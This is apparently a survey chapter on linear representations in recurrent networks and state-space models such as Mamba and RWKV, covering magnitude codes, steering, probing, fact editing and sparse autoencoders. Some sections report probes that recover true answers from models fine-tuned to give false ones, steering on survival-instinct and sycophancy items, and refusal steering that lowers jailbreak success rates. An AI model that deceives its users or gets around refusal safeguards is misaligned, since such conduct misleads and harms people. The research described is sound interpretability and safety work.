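All three results support the weak hypothesis. To test the strong one, Csordás and colleagues chose a task in which they knew what a network had to store. The network reads one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, then a marker that signals it to repeat the sequence. Each token it produces becomes its next input.

They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs because they carry only one vector. The update is

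$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $z_t$ is a gate and $u_t$ is new content. The simplest form of Mamba has the same kind of gated average, but in a GRU both $z_t$ and $u_t$ are non-linear functions of the previous state. The state after the last input token must hold the entire sequence, so Csordás and colleagues edited it there and checked whether the network then wrote the intended sequence. They trained networks with between 48 and 1,024 units. The smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without error, the next size 97%, and the larger ones all of them.

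Their first hypothesis was that the state has a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. To find these subspaces, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences, copied the values in some positions' subspaces from one state into the other, and had the network generate its output. For example, replacing the first and third positions of "X d Y c" with those of "b 4 a 1" should produce "b d a c". The edit worked in the widest networks but failed in the narrow ones.

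The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output could then reproduce any sequence that has no repeated tokens by finding the pair that begins with the token it just wrote and producing the second token. This hypothesis explained the networks with 256 units and about half of the edits in those with 128, but not the networks with 48 or 64.

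Csordás and colleagues based their third hypothesis on how the gates behaved. In a network with 1,024 units, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept a different token. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. They proposed that the small networks use an "onion representation", in which direction represents a token's identity and magnitude represents its position in the sequence.

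### Two letters at different magnitudes

Suppose that a network stores two letters, each A or B, in a state of two numbers. It represents A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and adds the first letter at full size and the second at 0.4 times its size. Csordás and colleagues use the same factor in a toy model. The four possible texts give these states:

| Text | Sum | State |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (1, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
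| AB | (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) | (1, 0.4) |
| BA | (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) | (0.4, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |

To repeat AB, the network compares the two numbers in its state. The first is larger, so it outputs A. It then receives A as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.4). The second number is now larger, so it outputs B. Each step removes the token with the largest remaining number.

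No single direction isolates either letter. A probe vector $w$ gives a text the score

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (\text{first letter}) + 0.4\, w \cdot (\text{second letter})$$

This score doesn't depend on the second letter only if A and B have the same dot product with $w$, but then it doesn't depend on the first letter either. By the same argument, a score that doesn't depend on the first letter can't depend on the second.

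A linear probe can still recover the first letter, because that letter contributes more to the score. The two numbers in each state always add to 1.4, so the first number alone identifies the text. It is 0 for BB, 0.4 for BA, 1 for AB and 1.4 for AA. A threshold at 0.7 separates the texts that begin with B from those that begin with A. In the same order, the second letters are B, A, B and A, so no threshold separates them. If the network instead stored each letter in a separate number, a linear probe could recover both.

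Steering has a similar problem. Adding (−0.4, 0.4) changes the second letter from A to B, and adding (−1, 1) does the same to the first letter. These edits have the same direction but different lengths. As the strength increases, AA becomes AB, then BA, then BB, so the second letter changes to B, back to A, and to B again. A researcher who tried only one strength could easily be wrong about which letters the direction controls.

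### Results by network size

To test the magnitude hypothesis in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced an old token at position $j$ with a new one by adding the scaled difference:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The factor $\gamma^j$ lets the scale shrink exponentially with position. The table gives the share of edits after which the network output exactly the intended sequence, and the accuracy of a linear probe trained to read the whole sequence from the state.

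| Test | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, one subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

The first row's test is harder than the next two because its edits often replaced several tokens at once. This difference cannot explain the failures at 48 and 64 units, where edits to pairs changed only one token at a time and still almost never worked. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, which removes the exponential shrinking, the magnitude edit succeeded only 21% of the time.

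The magnitude edit's success in wide networks is not evidence that they use a magnitude code, because the scale $s_j$ is a vector with a separate decay rate for each unit. By combining these rates, the edit can approximate a pattern in which different groups of units close at different times. The linear edits and the linear probe already explain the behaviour of the networks with 512 and 1,024 units.

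In the small networks with 64 units, a non-linear probe that read the whole sequence at once reached only 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for the linear probe. A probe designed to remove one token at a time reached 97%. If a linear probe and a standard non-linear probe both fail, that is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks a concept, because reading the code may take several steps.

### What the counterexample refutes

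Csordás and colleagues state the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general, and that claim fails. The small networks represent which token is in each position and use that information to do their task, but they have no linear subspace for each position. The hypothesis needs a separate test on language models, since these GRUs were trained on random symbols rather than language.

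The code in the small networks is still partly linear. The state is approximately a sum of vectors, one for each token, and adding a vector can change a token. But the code has no separate direction for each position. Adding the right vector changes the output, but a linear probe cannot read the concept. This is nearly the reverse of the case in which Galeone and colleagues could detect invented entities but could not steer the model as intended.

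Width matters because thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 token-position pairs, and a network with 64 units cannot give each pair a direction orthogonal to the rest. With a magnitude code, the network only has to distinguish 30 directions, which it reuses at different scales.

A network with a narrow state can still learn a linear code instead of one based on magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received blank tokens instead of their own output while they wrote, so they could not use feedback to remove tokens from the state one at a time. With 64 units, these networks still repeated every sequence, and a linear probe decoded their states with 89% accuracy. Linear edits to pairs of tokens succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 41% for magnitude edits. With 128 units, linear edits to single tokens succeeded every time, compared with 1% of the time in the networks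 with feedback. The code a network learns therefore depends on how it can read its memory as well as on how much memory it has.

### How much a copying task says about language models

We may learn little about language models from small networks copying random symbols. Linear codes replaced magnitude codes as the networks grew, and the task also differs from language modelling. A magnitude code works well for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but a language model often needs one fact from the middle of a text without recalling everything before it. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

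Numerical precision also limits magnitude codes. If each token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the one before, the ninth is stored at less than a thousandth of the scale of the first. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, so a single number could not hold both tokens. The GRUs still learned magnitude codes in bf16, perhaps because many units stored copies of the same information at different scales.

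The sceptic's reply has two weaknesses. First, the networks without feedback show that the bottleneck was not the whole cause, and ordinary language models do receive their own output as input. Second, large models may also be short of space, because they represent far more concepts than their residual streams have dimensions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this shortage could favour similar codes in large models, but they did not test this.

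The space a recurrent language model has for each token depends on whether one counts the states of all its blocks or only one. After 8,000 tokens, the combined states of Mamba 2.8B hold about 650 numbers per token, but the state of any one block holds only about ten. By comparison, the GRU with 64 units had about seven numbers for each of nine tokens, and the one with 1,024 units had about 114. The comparison is rough because Mamba must represent a much larger vocabulary but does not need to remember every token exactly. The comparison also does not rule out magnitude codes within a block.

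### A recurrent network trained on English words

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) used real words instead of random symbols in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied an LSTM with 128 units that reads the phonemes, or speech sounds, of an English word and then repeats them. It had learned the 30,000 most common English words and could also repeat 97.25% of invented words that follow English sound patterns.

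The network's state changed most when it read the first phoneme, and the change shrank at later positions, as a magnitude code predicts. But the direction of the change also depended on position, whereas a pure magnitude code would keep it fixed for a given phoneme. The same phoneme produced similar directions at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions.

Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which each phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates as position increases. They tested it by replacing one phoneme in the stored word and checking whether the network then pronounced the edited word. When the change turned a real word into an invented one, spiral-based edits succeeded 72% of the time and the magnitude edits of Csordás and colleagues 63%. When it turned an invented word into a real one, the figures were 93% and 90%. Edits that assumed a separate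 subspace for each position succeeded 0% and 10% of the time, respectively, in these two tests.

The rotation seems to be responsible for the improvement, since shrinking alone reached 64% and adding rotation raised this to 72%. The spiral edit also has fewer adjustable parameters than the original magnitude edit. Still, all these results come from one trained network.

A simple linear recurrence, $h_t = W h_{t-1} + x_t$, shows how magnitude, spiral and linear codes are related. After the network has read $L$ tokens, its state is

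$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} W^{L-j} x_j$$

so the matrix $W$ determines what happens to a token's vector as it ages. If $W$ only shrinks vectors, old and new tokens share the same directions and differ in size. If it also rotates them, the result is a spiral. If it moves each token into unused dimensions, every position gets its own subspace and a linear probe can read it. The last option needs the most room. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a linear recurrence that must keep $d$ features for up to $\tau$ steps has $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age to keep available.

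A network can fall between these cases. In the LSTM, the directions at distant positions are nearly perpendicular, which suggests that a code can gradually become more linear as positions move apart. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether wider networks rotate the vectors further, which could connect the magnitude codes of small GRUs to the separate subspaces of large ones.

### Evidence from language models

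As of December 2026, no one seems to have directly tested for magnitude codes in a pretrained Mamba or RWKV model. The closest evidence comes from *Retrievit* (2026), which trained models to give the position of a queried token. In models with at least one state-space block, the vectors for the position labels lay in a low-dimensional subspace, with neighbouring positions close together. These vectors represent the labels the models output, so they don't show how the recurrent state stores tokens at different positions.

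Mamba-2's update rule would permit either a linear code or a magnitude code, depending on which keys the model learns. Perpendicular keys keep the stored values separate, so a linear probe can read each one. If the model instead writes two values under the same key, the result is a magnitude code, in which the older value is smaller because the state shrinks before the newer one is written.

For transformers, the best related evidence comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They approximated a network's representation of a sequence by a formula that combines each item with its position:

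$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the item, $r_i$ is a vector for its position, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one by each entry of the other. McCoy and colleagues studied 64-unit GRUs that copy lists of up to six letters. When they replaced the networks' state with one computed from this formula, the networks still wrote the whole list correctly more than 99% of the time on average. The formula also fitted small transformers and seven large language models. In the language model GPT-OSS-20b, edits based on the formula changed the output as intended about 90% of the time on average.

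The formula also covers magnitude codes, so this is not evidence against them. In the example with letters A and B, the position vectors are the numbers 1 and 0.4. McCoy and colleagues note that a linear method can recover every item exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two single numbers can never meet this condition. A good fit therefore shows that a network combines items with positions systematically, but does not show whether a linear probe could separate them.

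Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, but their result is sometimes discussed as if it applied directly to transformers. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers and attributes part of the evidence for onion codes to small language models. Lee and colleagues' survey lists magnitude codes only for GRUs. Its non-linear examples in transformers include spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition.

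## Probing and steering the residual stream of Mamba and RWKV

The evidence for magnitude codes comes from small networks trained on narrow tasks. Pretrained recurrent language models are much larger, and Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream, so researchers can apply the methods that find concept directions in transformers with few changes. Paulo and colleagues made the first broad attempt in 2024. They repeated three experiments from research on transformers: steering a model's answers with a difference in means, reading its next-token predictions from intermediate layers, and probing for the true answer in models fine-tuned to give false ones. The AAAI conference published the work in April 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

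Paulo and colleagues' closest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size. Both were pretrained on SlimPajama, a public text collection, so training data is unlikely to explain a difference between them. For the steering experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat dataset, OpenHermes 2.5. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, but this pair is less well matched because the models had different pretraining data, and Llama had Meta's own chat training while RWKV was fine-tuned on OpenHermes. If they respond differently to steering, recurrence is only one of several possible causes.

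### Steering multiple-choice answers

The steering experiment used questions with two answer choices about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers want. Each question comes in two versions, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and one ending with the other letter.

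The researchers used contrastive activation addition. They ran the model on both versions of each question and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. For each layer, they computed the difference between the two versions' mean activations. They then added a multiple of this difference to the residual stream while the model answered questions, and measured the probability it gave to the answer that shows the behaviour.

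In all four models, steering worked best in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, barely changed in either model. Because BTLM, a transformer, had the same weakness, these failures are not evidence that Mamba in particular lacks the directions. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), how well steering works varies widely with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer.

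Among the larger models, RWKV responded less to steering than Llama on some behaviours, again including sycophancy and refusal, but its response was more regular. Positive and negative multipliers had consistent effects across RWKV's layers, while a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger effect in Llama.

The headline figures probably overstate the effects. For each positive multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer where the behaviour became most probable, and for each negative multiplier, the layer where it became least probable. Even a useless direction would seem to work under this rule, because random variation between layers would produce a high value for one sign and a low value for the other. The paper describes no control that applies the same selection to random directions, which would show how much of the 0.15 is due to chance. The consistency across RWKV's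 layers is better evidence because it does not depend on choosing the best layer.

The figures also cannot establish that Mamba is harder to steer than BTLM, because the two maxima differ by only 0.05 and are for different behaviours.

### Steering through the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers, because recurrent models compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state. To test this, they computed a second difference in means from the states and added it to the state instead of the residual stream. State steering changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had slightly more effect than steering only one, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, steering both had slightly less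 effect than steering only one.

They suggest that the two edits overlap. A recurrent layer computes its state from the residual stream, so editing the residual stream already changes the state that the second edit targets.

Overlap alone cannot explain why the second edit added little in the experiment. If everything after the edits were linear, two edits in the same direction would add up exactly, so the effect must level off at some later step. One such step is converting scores into probabilities. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.5 and each edit alone raises it to 0.65. Each edit then adds 0.62 to the log-odds, and together they add 1.24, which gives a probability of about 0.775. The combined gain is 0.275 instead of 0.30, a much smaller shortfall than in the experiment. The normalisation and gating in the model's layers may account for much of the rest.

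State steering also affected longer texts. The researchers asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs, and computed a direction from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English". They added this direction to the state once, scaled by 0.5, just before the response, and the model wrote its story in French. One edit was enough because the state carries over from token to token, whereas steering the residual stream normally requires an edit at every token.

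The strength of the edit mattered here too. A direction for text-message style produced a few excited sentences about new earphones at a multiplier of 1, but only "U ok?" at a multiplier of 2. These are individual examples, and Paulo and colleagues did not score a larger set of outputs.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The second experiment measured how early in the stack a model's next-token prediction becomes readable. The final residual vector is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add to it, so the vocabulary scores are

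$$\text{scores} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big) W_U$$

The logit lens, a method from 2020, leaves out the later layers' contributions:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. It is often a poor prediction in early layers, which may hold the relevant information along different directions from those that the unembedding reads. The tuned lens corrects for this with a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

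$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final one.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for RWKV-v4 3B and three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared them with lenses for Pythia transformers. All these models were pretrained on the same text collection, the Pile. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a prediction gives more probability to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 20 tokens. At every layer the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

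Mamba differed in its early layers, because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Before the first layer, the residual vector is the embedding $e_x$ of the current token $x$. Apart from the rescaling, the logit lens gives each vocabulary token $v$ the score $e_x \cdot e_v$, which is usually highest when $v$ is $x$. The lens therefore predicts that the current token will repeat, which is usually wrong. In an example from Mamba-130M, even the tuned lens returned the input tokens in the early layers. At the same relative depth, tuned lenses had higher perplexity in Mamba than in RWKV-v4 or Pythia at every size, and Paulo and colleagues suspect the shared matrix causes this too. Sharing the matrix is unrelated to recurrence, and some transformers also do it.

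The tuned lens result is evidence of linear structure in the middle layers of recurrent models, where the architecture does not require it. In the last layer, predictions must be linearly readable because the unembedding is a linear map. But the result provides little evidence about concepts such as sentiment or truth, because a lens is trained only to predict the next token.

### True answers in models fine-tuned to give false ones

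The third experiment provides the strongest probing evidence. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained the name Bob. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba 2.8B and of BTLM for each of eleven tasks, including naming capitals, judging sentiment and doing arithmetic.

Linear probes were trained on the residual stream using easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. Only questions on which Alice and Bob would disagree were counted. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A probe that tracked the truth would score close to 1, one that tracked Bob's answers would score close to 0, and chance is 0.5. This test is stricter than ordinary held-out accuracy.

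The table gives the averages over the eleven tasks.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Probes on contrast pairs compare the model's activations for two versions of a question, one with each possible answer. The last two methods look for a direction without using labels. For logistic regression on contrast pairs in BTLM, the paper's summary gives 0.52, but the eleven task scores average 0.71.

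The difference in means did best in both models, and the Fisher discriminant did worst of the methods that use labels. The discriminant also adjusts for how activations vary within each class, and that variation may have changed between easy Alice questions and hard Bob questions.

With the difference in means, Mamba's small lead over BTLM comes almost entirely from science questions, where the probe scored 0.91 in Mamba and 0.67 in BTLM. Without that task, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. Mamba's lead is larger with logistic regression, and most of it remains without the science questions, at about 0.75 to 0.68. The difference in means failed on the same tasks in both models, scoring 0.49 in Mamba and 0.55 in BTLM on modular addition, and 0.52 and 0.54 on squaring. The models' own answers to hard Alice questions about modular addition were barely better than chance, so there may have been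 nothing for the probes to find. On squaring, the models' own answers scored 0.77 and 0.76, so the probes missed something that both models could partly compute.

Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect from the probes' outputs when the model was in a Bob context. They combined the outputs from all layers and flagged examples that lay far from the typical easy Alice example. With difference-in-means probes, this detector scored 0.82 in Mamba and 0.85 in BTLM.

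The experiment is good evidence that Mamba represents true answers linearly even in contexts where it has learned to give false ones. The researchers did not edit the directions that the probes found, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses them.

### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

Truth and sentiment each have two values, so a single direction can represent each one. A fact such as "Michael Jordan played basketball" links a subject to one of many possible answers, and the natural linear model of that link is a matrix that maps the subject's vector to the answer's. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested whether such matrices exist in Mamba 2.8B and in the transformer Pythia-2.8B.

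They first located where each model recalls facts, by a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject and replaced one activation with the saved one from the Jordan prompt. If the patch restores the answer "basketball", the activation carries information that matters for the answer. The effect of a patch is

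$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in one of the three runs. An effect of 1 means that the patch restored the original probability completely.

Across 400 facts, patches to Mamba's residual stream had large effects in two places: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same two places in transformers. Within each Mamba block, the output of the recurrence mattered mainly at the second place, like the output of attention in a transformer. Feed-forward networks in transformers matter strongly only at the first place, but no part of a Mamba block showed this pattern.

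To trace how information moves between the two places, Sharma and colleagues stopped individual tokens from passing information forward by replacing their input to the convolution and the recurrence with an average. Blocking the subject around layers 43–48 sharply reduced the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the model sends information about the subject to later tokens in those layers. Cutting the link between a single pair of tokens is possible in a transformer but difficult in Mamba, because Mamba's convolution also spreads each token's information to the next three. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues later adapted the method to Mamba and Mamba-2 and found that some patterns differ between models.

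Sharma and colleagues also edited facts by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$. For a false statement such as "Emmanuel Macron is the President of England", it takes the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token as the key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and adds a matrix $\Delta$ of rank one so that

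$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

A good edit should also work when the question is reworded and not affect related subjects. In transformers, researchers apply ROME to the feed-forward networks, which Mamba does not have. On 2,000 test cases, edits to any of three projection matrices in Mamba's block could succeed across a range of early and middle layers, but edits to the output projection worked best.

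ROME's success means that a change tied to one input direction can alter Mamba's output about a subject. This is only indirect evidence for linear concept representations, because the method searches for whatever value produces the desired answer, and the model may never have used that value before the edit.

### Testing whether factual relations are linear

The direct test of linearity approximates the model's whole computation from subject to answer. Let $s$ be the residual vector at the subject's last token in some layer, and let $F(s, r)$ be the vector from which the model predicts the answer for relation $r$. Sharma and colleagues approximated it by

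$$F(s, r) \approx \beta J s + b$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $F$ with respect to $s$, averaged over five example subjects, and $b$ is an averaged offset. The layer, the scale $\beta$ and the rank of $J$ came from a search over settings. The formula was then tested by substituting it for the model's computation and counting how often it still gave the right answer.

The formula was right more than half the time for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and for 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers. The 50% threshold favours relations with few answers, since guessing would reach it when there are only two.

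These results support the weak linear representation hypothesis about as well in Mamba as in Pythia. Most relations fell short of the threshold in both models, but this does not prove that those relations are non-linear, because a matrix estimated from five examples may be inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that both architectures recall facts at the end of the subject's name because they predict text from left to right, and this is the first point at which they can identify the subject.

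### Amplifying activations without a concept

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "steering", but for an intervention that has little to do with concept directions. Multiplying some of the activations in state-space models by a constant improved performance by an average of 8.27% over six benchmarks. The abstract of the conference version gives the number of models as five, but the full paper gives it as seven.

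They developed the method on Mamba-130M. A measure of how each layer spreads its computation over its parameters peaked at layer 20, which they interpreted as a bottleneck. Of the 768 activation subspaces in that layer, they kept the 668 whose activations varied strongly across texts. They set each one to zero in turn and measured the effect on next-token accuracy. Removing any one of 435 subspaces reduced accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied these by 5. Removing any one of another 155 made little difference, and they multiplied these by 2. In total, the intervention amplified 590 of the 768 subspaces, or 77%.

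This procedure does not identify a concept. Mohan and colleagues did not compare texts with and without some property, and they measured general performance rather than a change toward a particular kind of output. Multiplying by 5 also moves the activations (1, −2) and (−1, 2) in opposite directions, to (5, −10) and (−5, 10), whereas adding a vector would move both the same way. Amplification strengthens whatever the layer already represents, and it could help a model whether or not its concepts were linear.

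The evidence for the gain is also mixed. The paper reports that Mamba's largest improvement, 17.5%, was on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in a comparison of different targets on the same benchmark, the chosen intervention scored 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model, while amplifying random subspaces in the layer reduced the score to 67%.

### Harmful requests and refusal in 7B models

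In September 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan reported a much stronger steering result for recurrent models in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a study of how models recognise and refuse harmful requests. Their main recurrent model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. They also tested RWKV-6 7B, several transformers and a hybrid.

They first trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They tested the probes on requests with matched wording and sentence structure, so that surface features would be of little help. A probe given only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these requests. A probe on the output of Falcon-Mamba's block, before the model adds it to the residual stream, scored 0.99. A probe on Mamba's step size $\Delta$, which controls how strongly each token updates the state, scored 0.95, and probes on the input-dependent coefficients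 $B$ and $C$ scored 0.79 and 0.78. Across five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, probes on $\Delta$ scored between 0.89 and 0.99. In Codestral-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-2 model, a probe on the block output scored 1.00.

The concept can also be read from the step size $\Delta$, but the model does not seem to use it in that form. When Bosco and Srinivasan fixed $\Delta$ at a constant value, the model refused as before.

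The steering method added the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests to the outputs of several layers whenever a probe classified a request as harmful. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

| Model | Type | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 98.0% | 5.0% |
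| RWKV-6 7B | RWKV | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The RWKV figures come from only 40 requests. Another test on that model set the steering strength relative to the activation vector's length. Steering reduced the success rate to 17.5%, compared with 82.5% for a random direction of equal size. Removing the direction instead made the recurrent models refuse less often.

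The direction controls refusal more than it controls the model's judgement of what is harmful. When Bosco and Srinivasan added it on every request, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of safe requests that merely sounded harmful, compared with 12% without steering. Steering therefore relies on the probe to distinguish these requests from harmful ones. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe flags a request is about as effective as steering.

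### Where to measure the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan found that where they measured the direction mattered more than where they added it. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction measured at the block output reduced the jailbreak's success rate to 6%, whether they added it to the block output or to the residual stream. When they measured the direction in the residual stream and applied it at the same strength, the success rate was 100%, but most of those outputs were repetitive text that the automated judge counted as compliance. In Mistral, the direction measured at the block output gave 15% when added to the block output and 23% when added to the residual stream, while the direction measured in the residual stream gave 48%, so the problem is not specific to recurrent models.

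One possible reason follows from how the residual stream works. The vector after layer $\ell$ is the embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far, so the difference in means is also a sum:

$$d^{\,\text{residual}}_\ell = d^{\,\text{embedding}} + \sum_{i \le \ell} d^{\,\text{block}}_i$$

Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and style as well as in harm, and every earlier layer can add such differences to the residual stream. The output of a single block contains only what that block adds. The residual direction still steered the model coherently over a narrow range of low strengths.

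In Mamba, researchers can also measure the wrong vector because of the mismatch in its code that Jiang corrected. The residual vector that the code returns differs from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the stack and by more than 90% near either end.

These findings make it unlikely that recurrent models in general lack a direction that controls refusal, despite the weak results from 2024. Paulo and colleagues measured their directions in the residual stream, and scored the probability of a multiple-choice letter instead of whether the model refused. They also used models with ordinary chat fine-tuning, while Falcon-Mamba could already refuse many harmful requests. Any of these differences could explain why their results were weaker.

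### The range of models tested

There are few results for the newest recurrent designs. Wang and Reid steered Mamba-2 2.7B and Mamba-3 1.5B toward chosen words, but their main edits changed the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. As of December 2026, there seems to be no comparable study of concept directions in RWKV-7 or in xLSTM, a modern extension of the LSTM.

Some later probing work also does not test linearity. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the token outputs of Mamba-130M over each sentence and trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the averages. It was 84.4% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the same method on RoBERTa, a transformer of about the same size. Because the classifier had a non-linear hidden layer, its accuracy shows that the outputs contain information about sentiment but not that this information lies along a direction.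 The gap is not clear evidence against recurrence, since RoBERTa uses context from both directions and Mamba only from the left.

The largest purely recurrent models in these studies have about 7 billion parameters, and most of the detailed experiments used models with 2.8 billion or fewer. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as Falcon-Mamba-7B and uses about 15 times as many for each token. It also combines attention layers, recurrent layers and experts, so a concept direction in its residual stream could come from any of these.

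## Whether Mamba and transformers learn the same features

Researchers have found directions for truth and for refusal in both Mamba and transformers. They chose these concepts in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how much the two kinds of model have in common overall. Two models could both encode concepts linearly but learn different concepts. They could also learn the same concepts, but one model might encode some of them in a form that no linear probe can detect. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to compare what models learn without choosing the concepts first.

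### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. It first computes how active each feature $i$ is, and then adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature therefore has two vectors: $w_i$ detects it, much like a linear probe, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the sum. Training adjusts both to minimise

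$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two. Training uses no labels. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

### Matching features in Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Both models were trained on the Pile and have a 768-dimensional residual stream. Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24.

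The two residual streams have no coordinates in common, so comparing the features' directions would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues instead compared when the features were active. They ran both models on the same million tokens of web text, which was possible because the models split text into tokens in the same way. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations had the highest correlation with it:

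$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i^{\,\text{Pythia}},\ f_j^{\,\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

A correlation of 1 means two features rise and fall together exactly, even if one is always twice as strong. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95.

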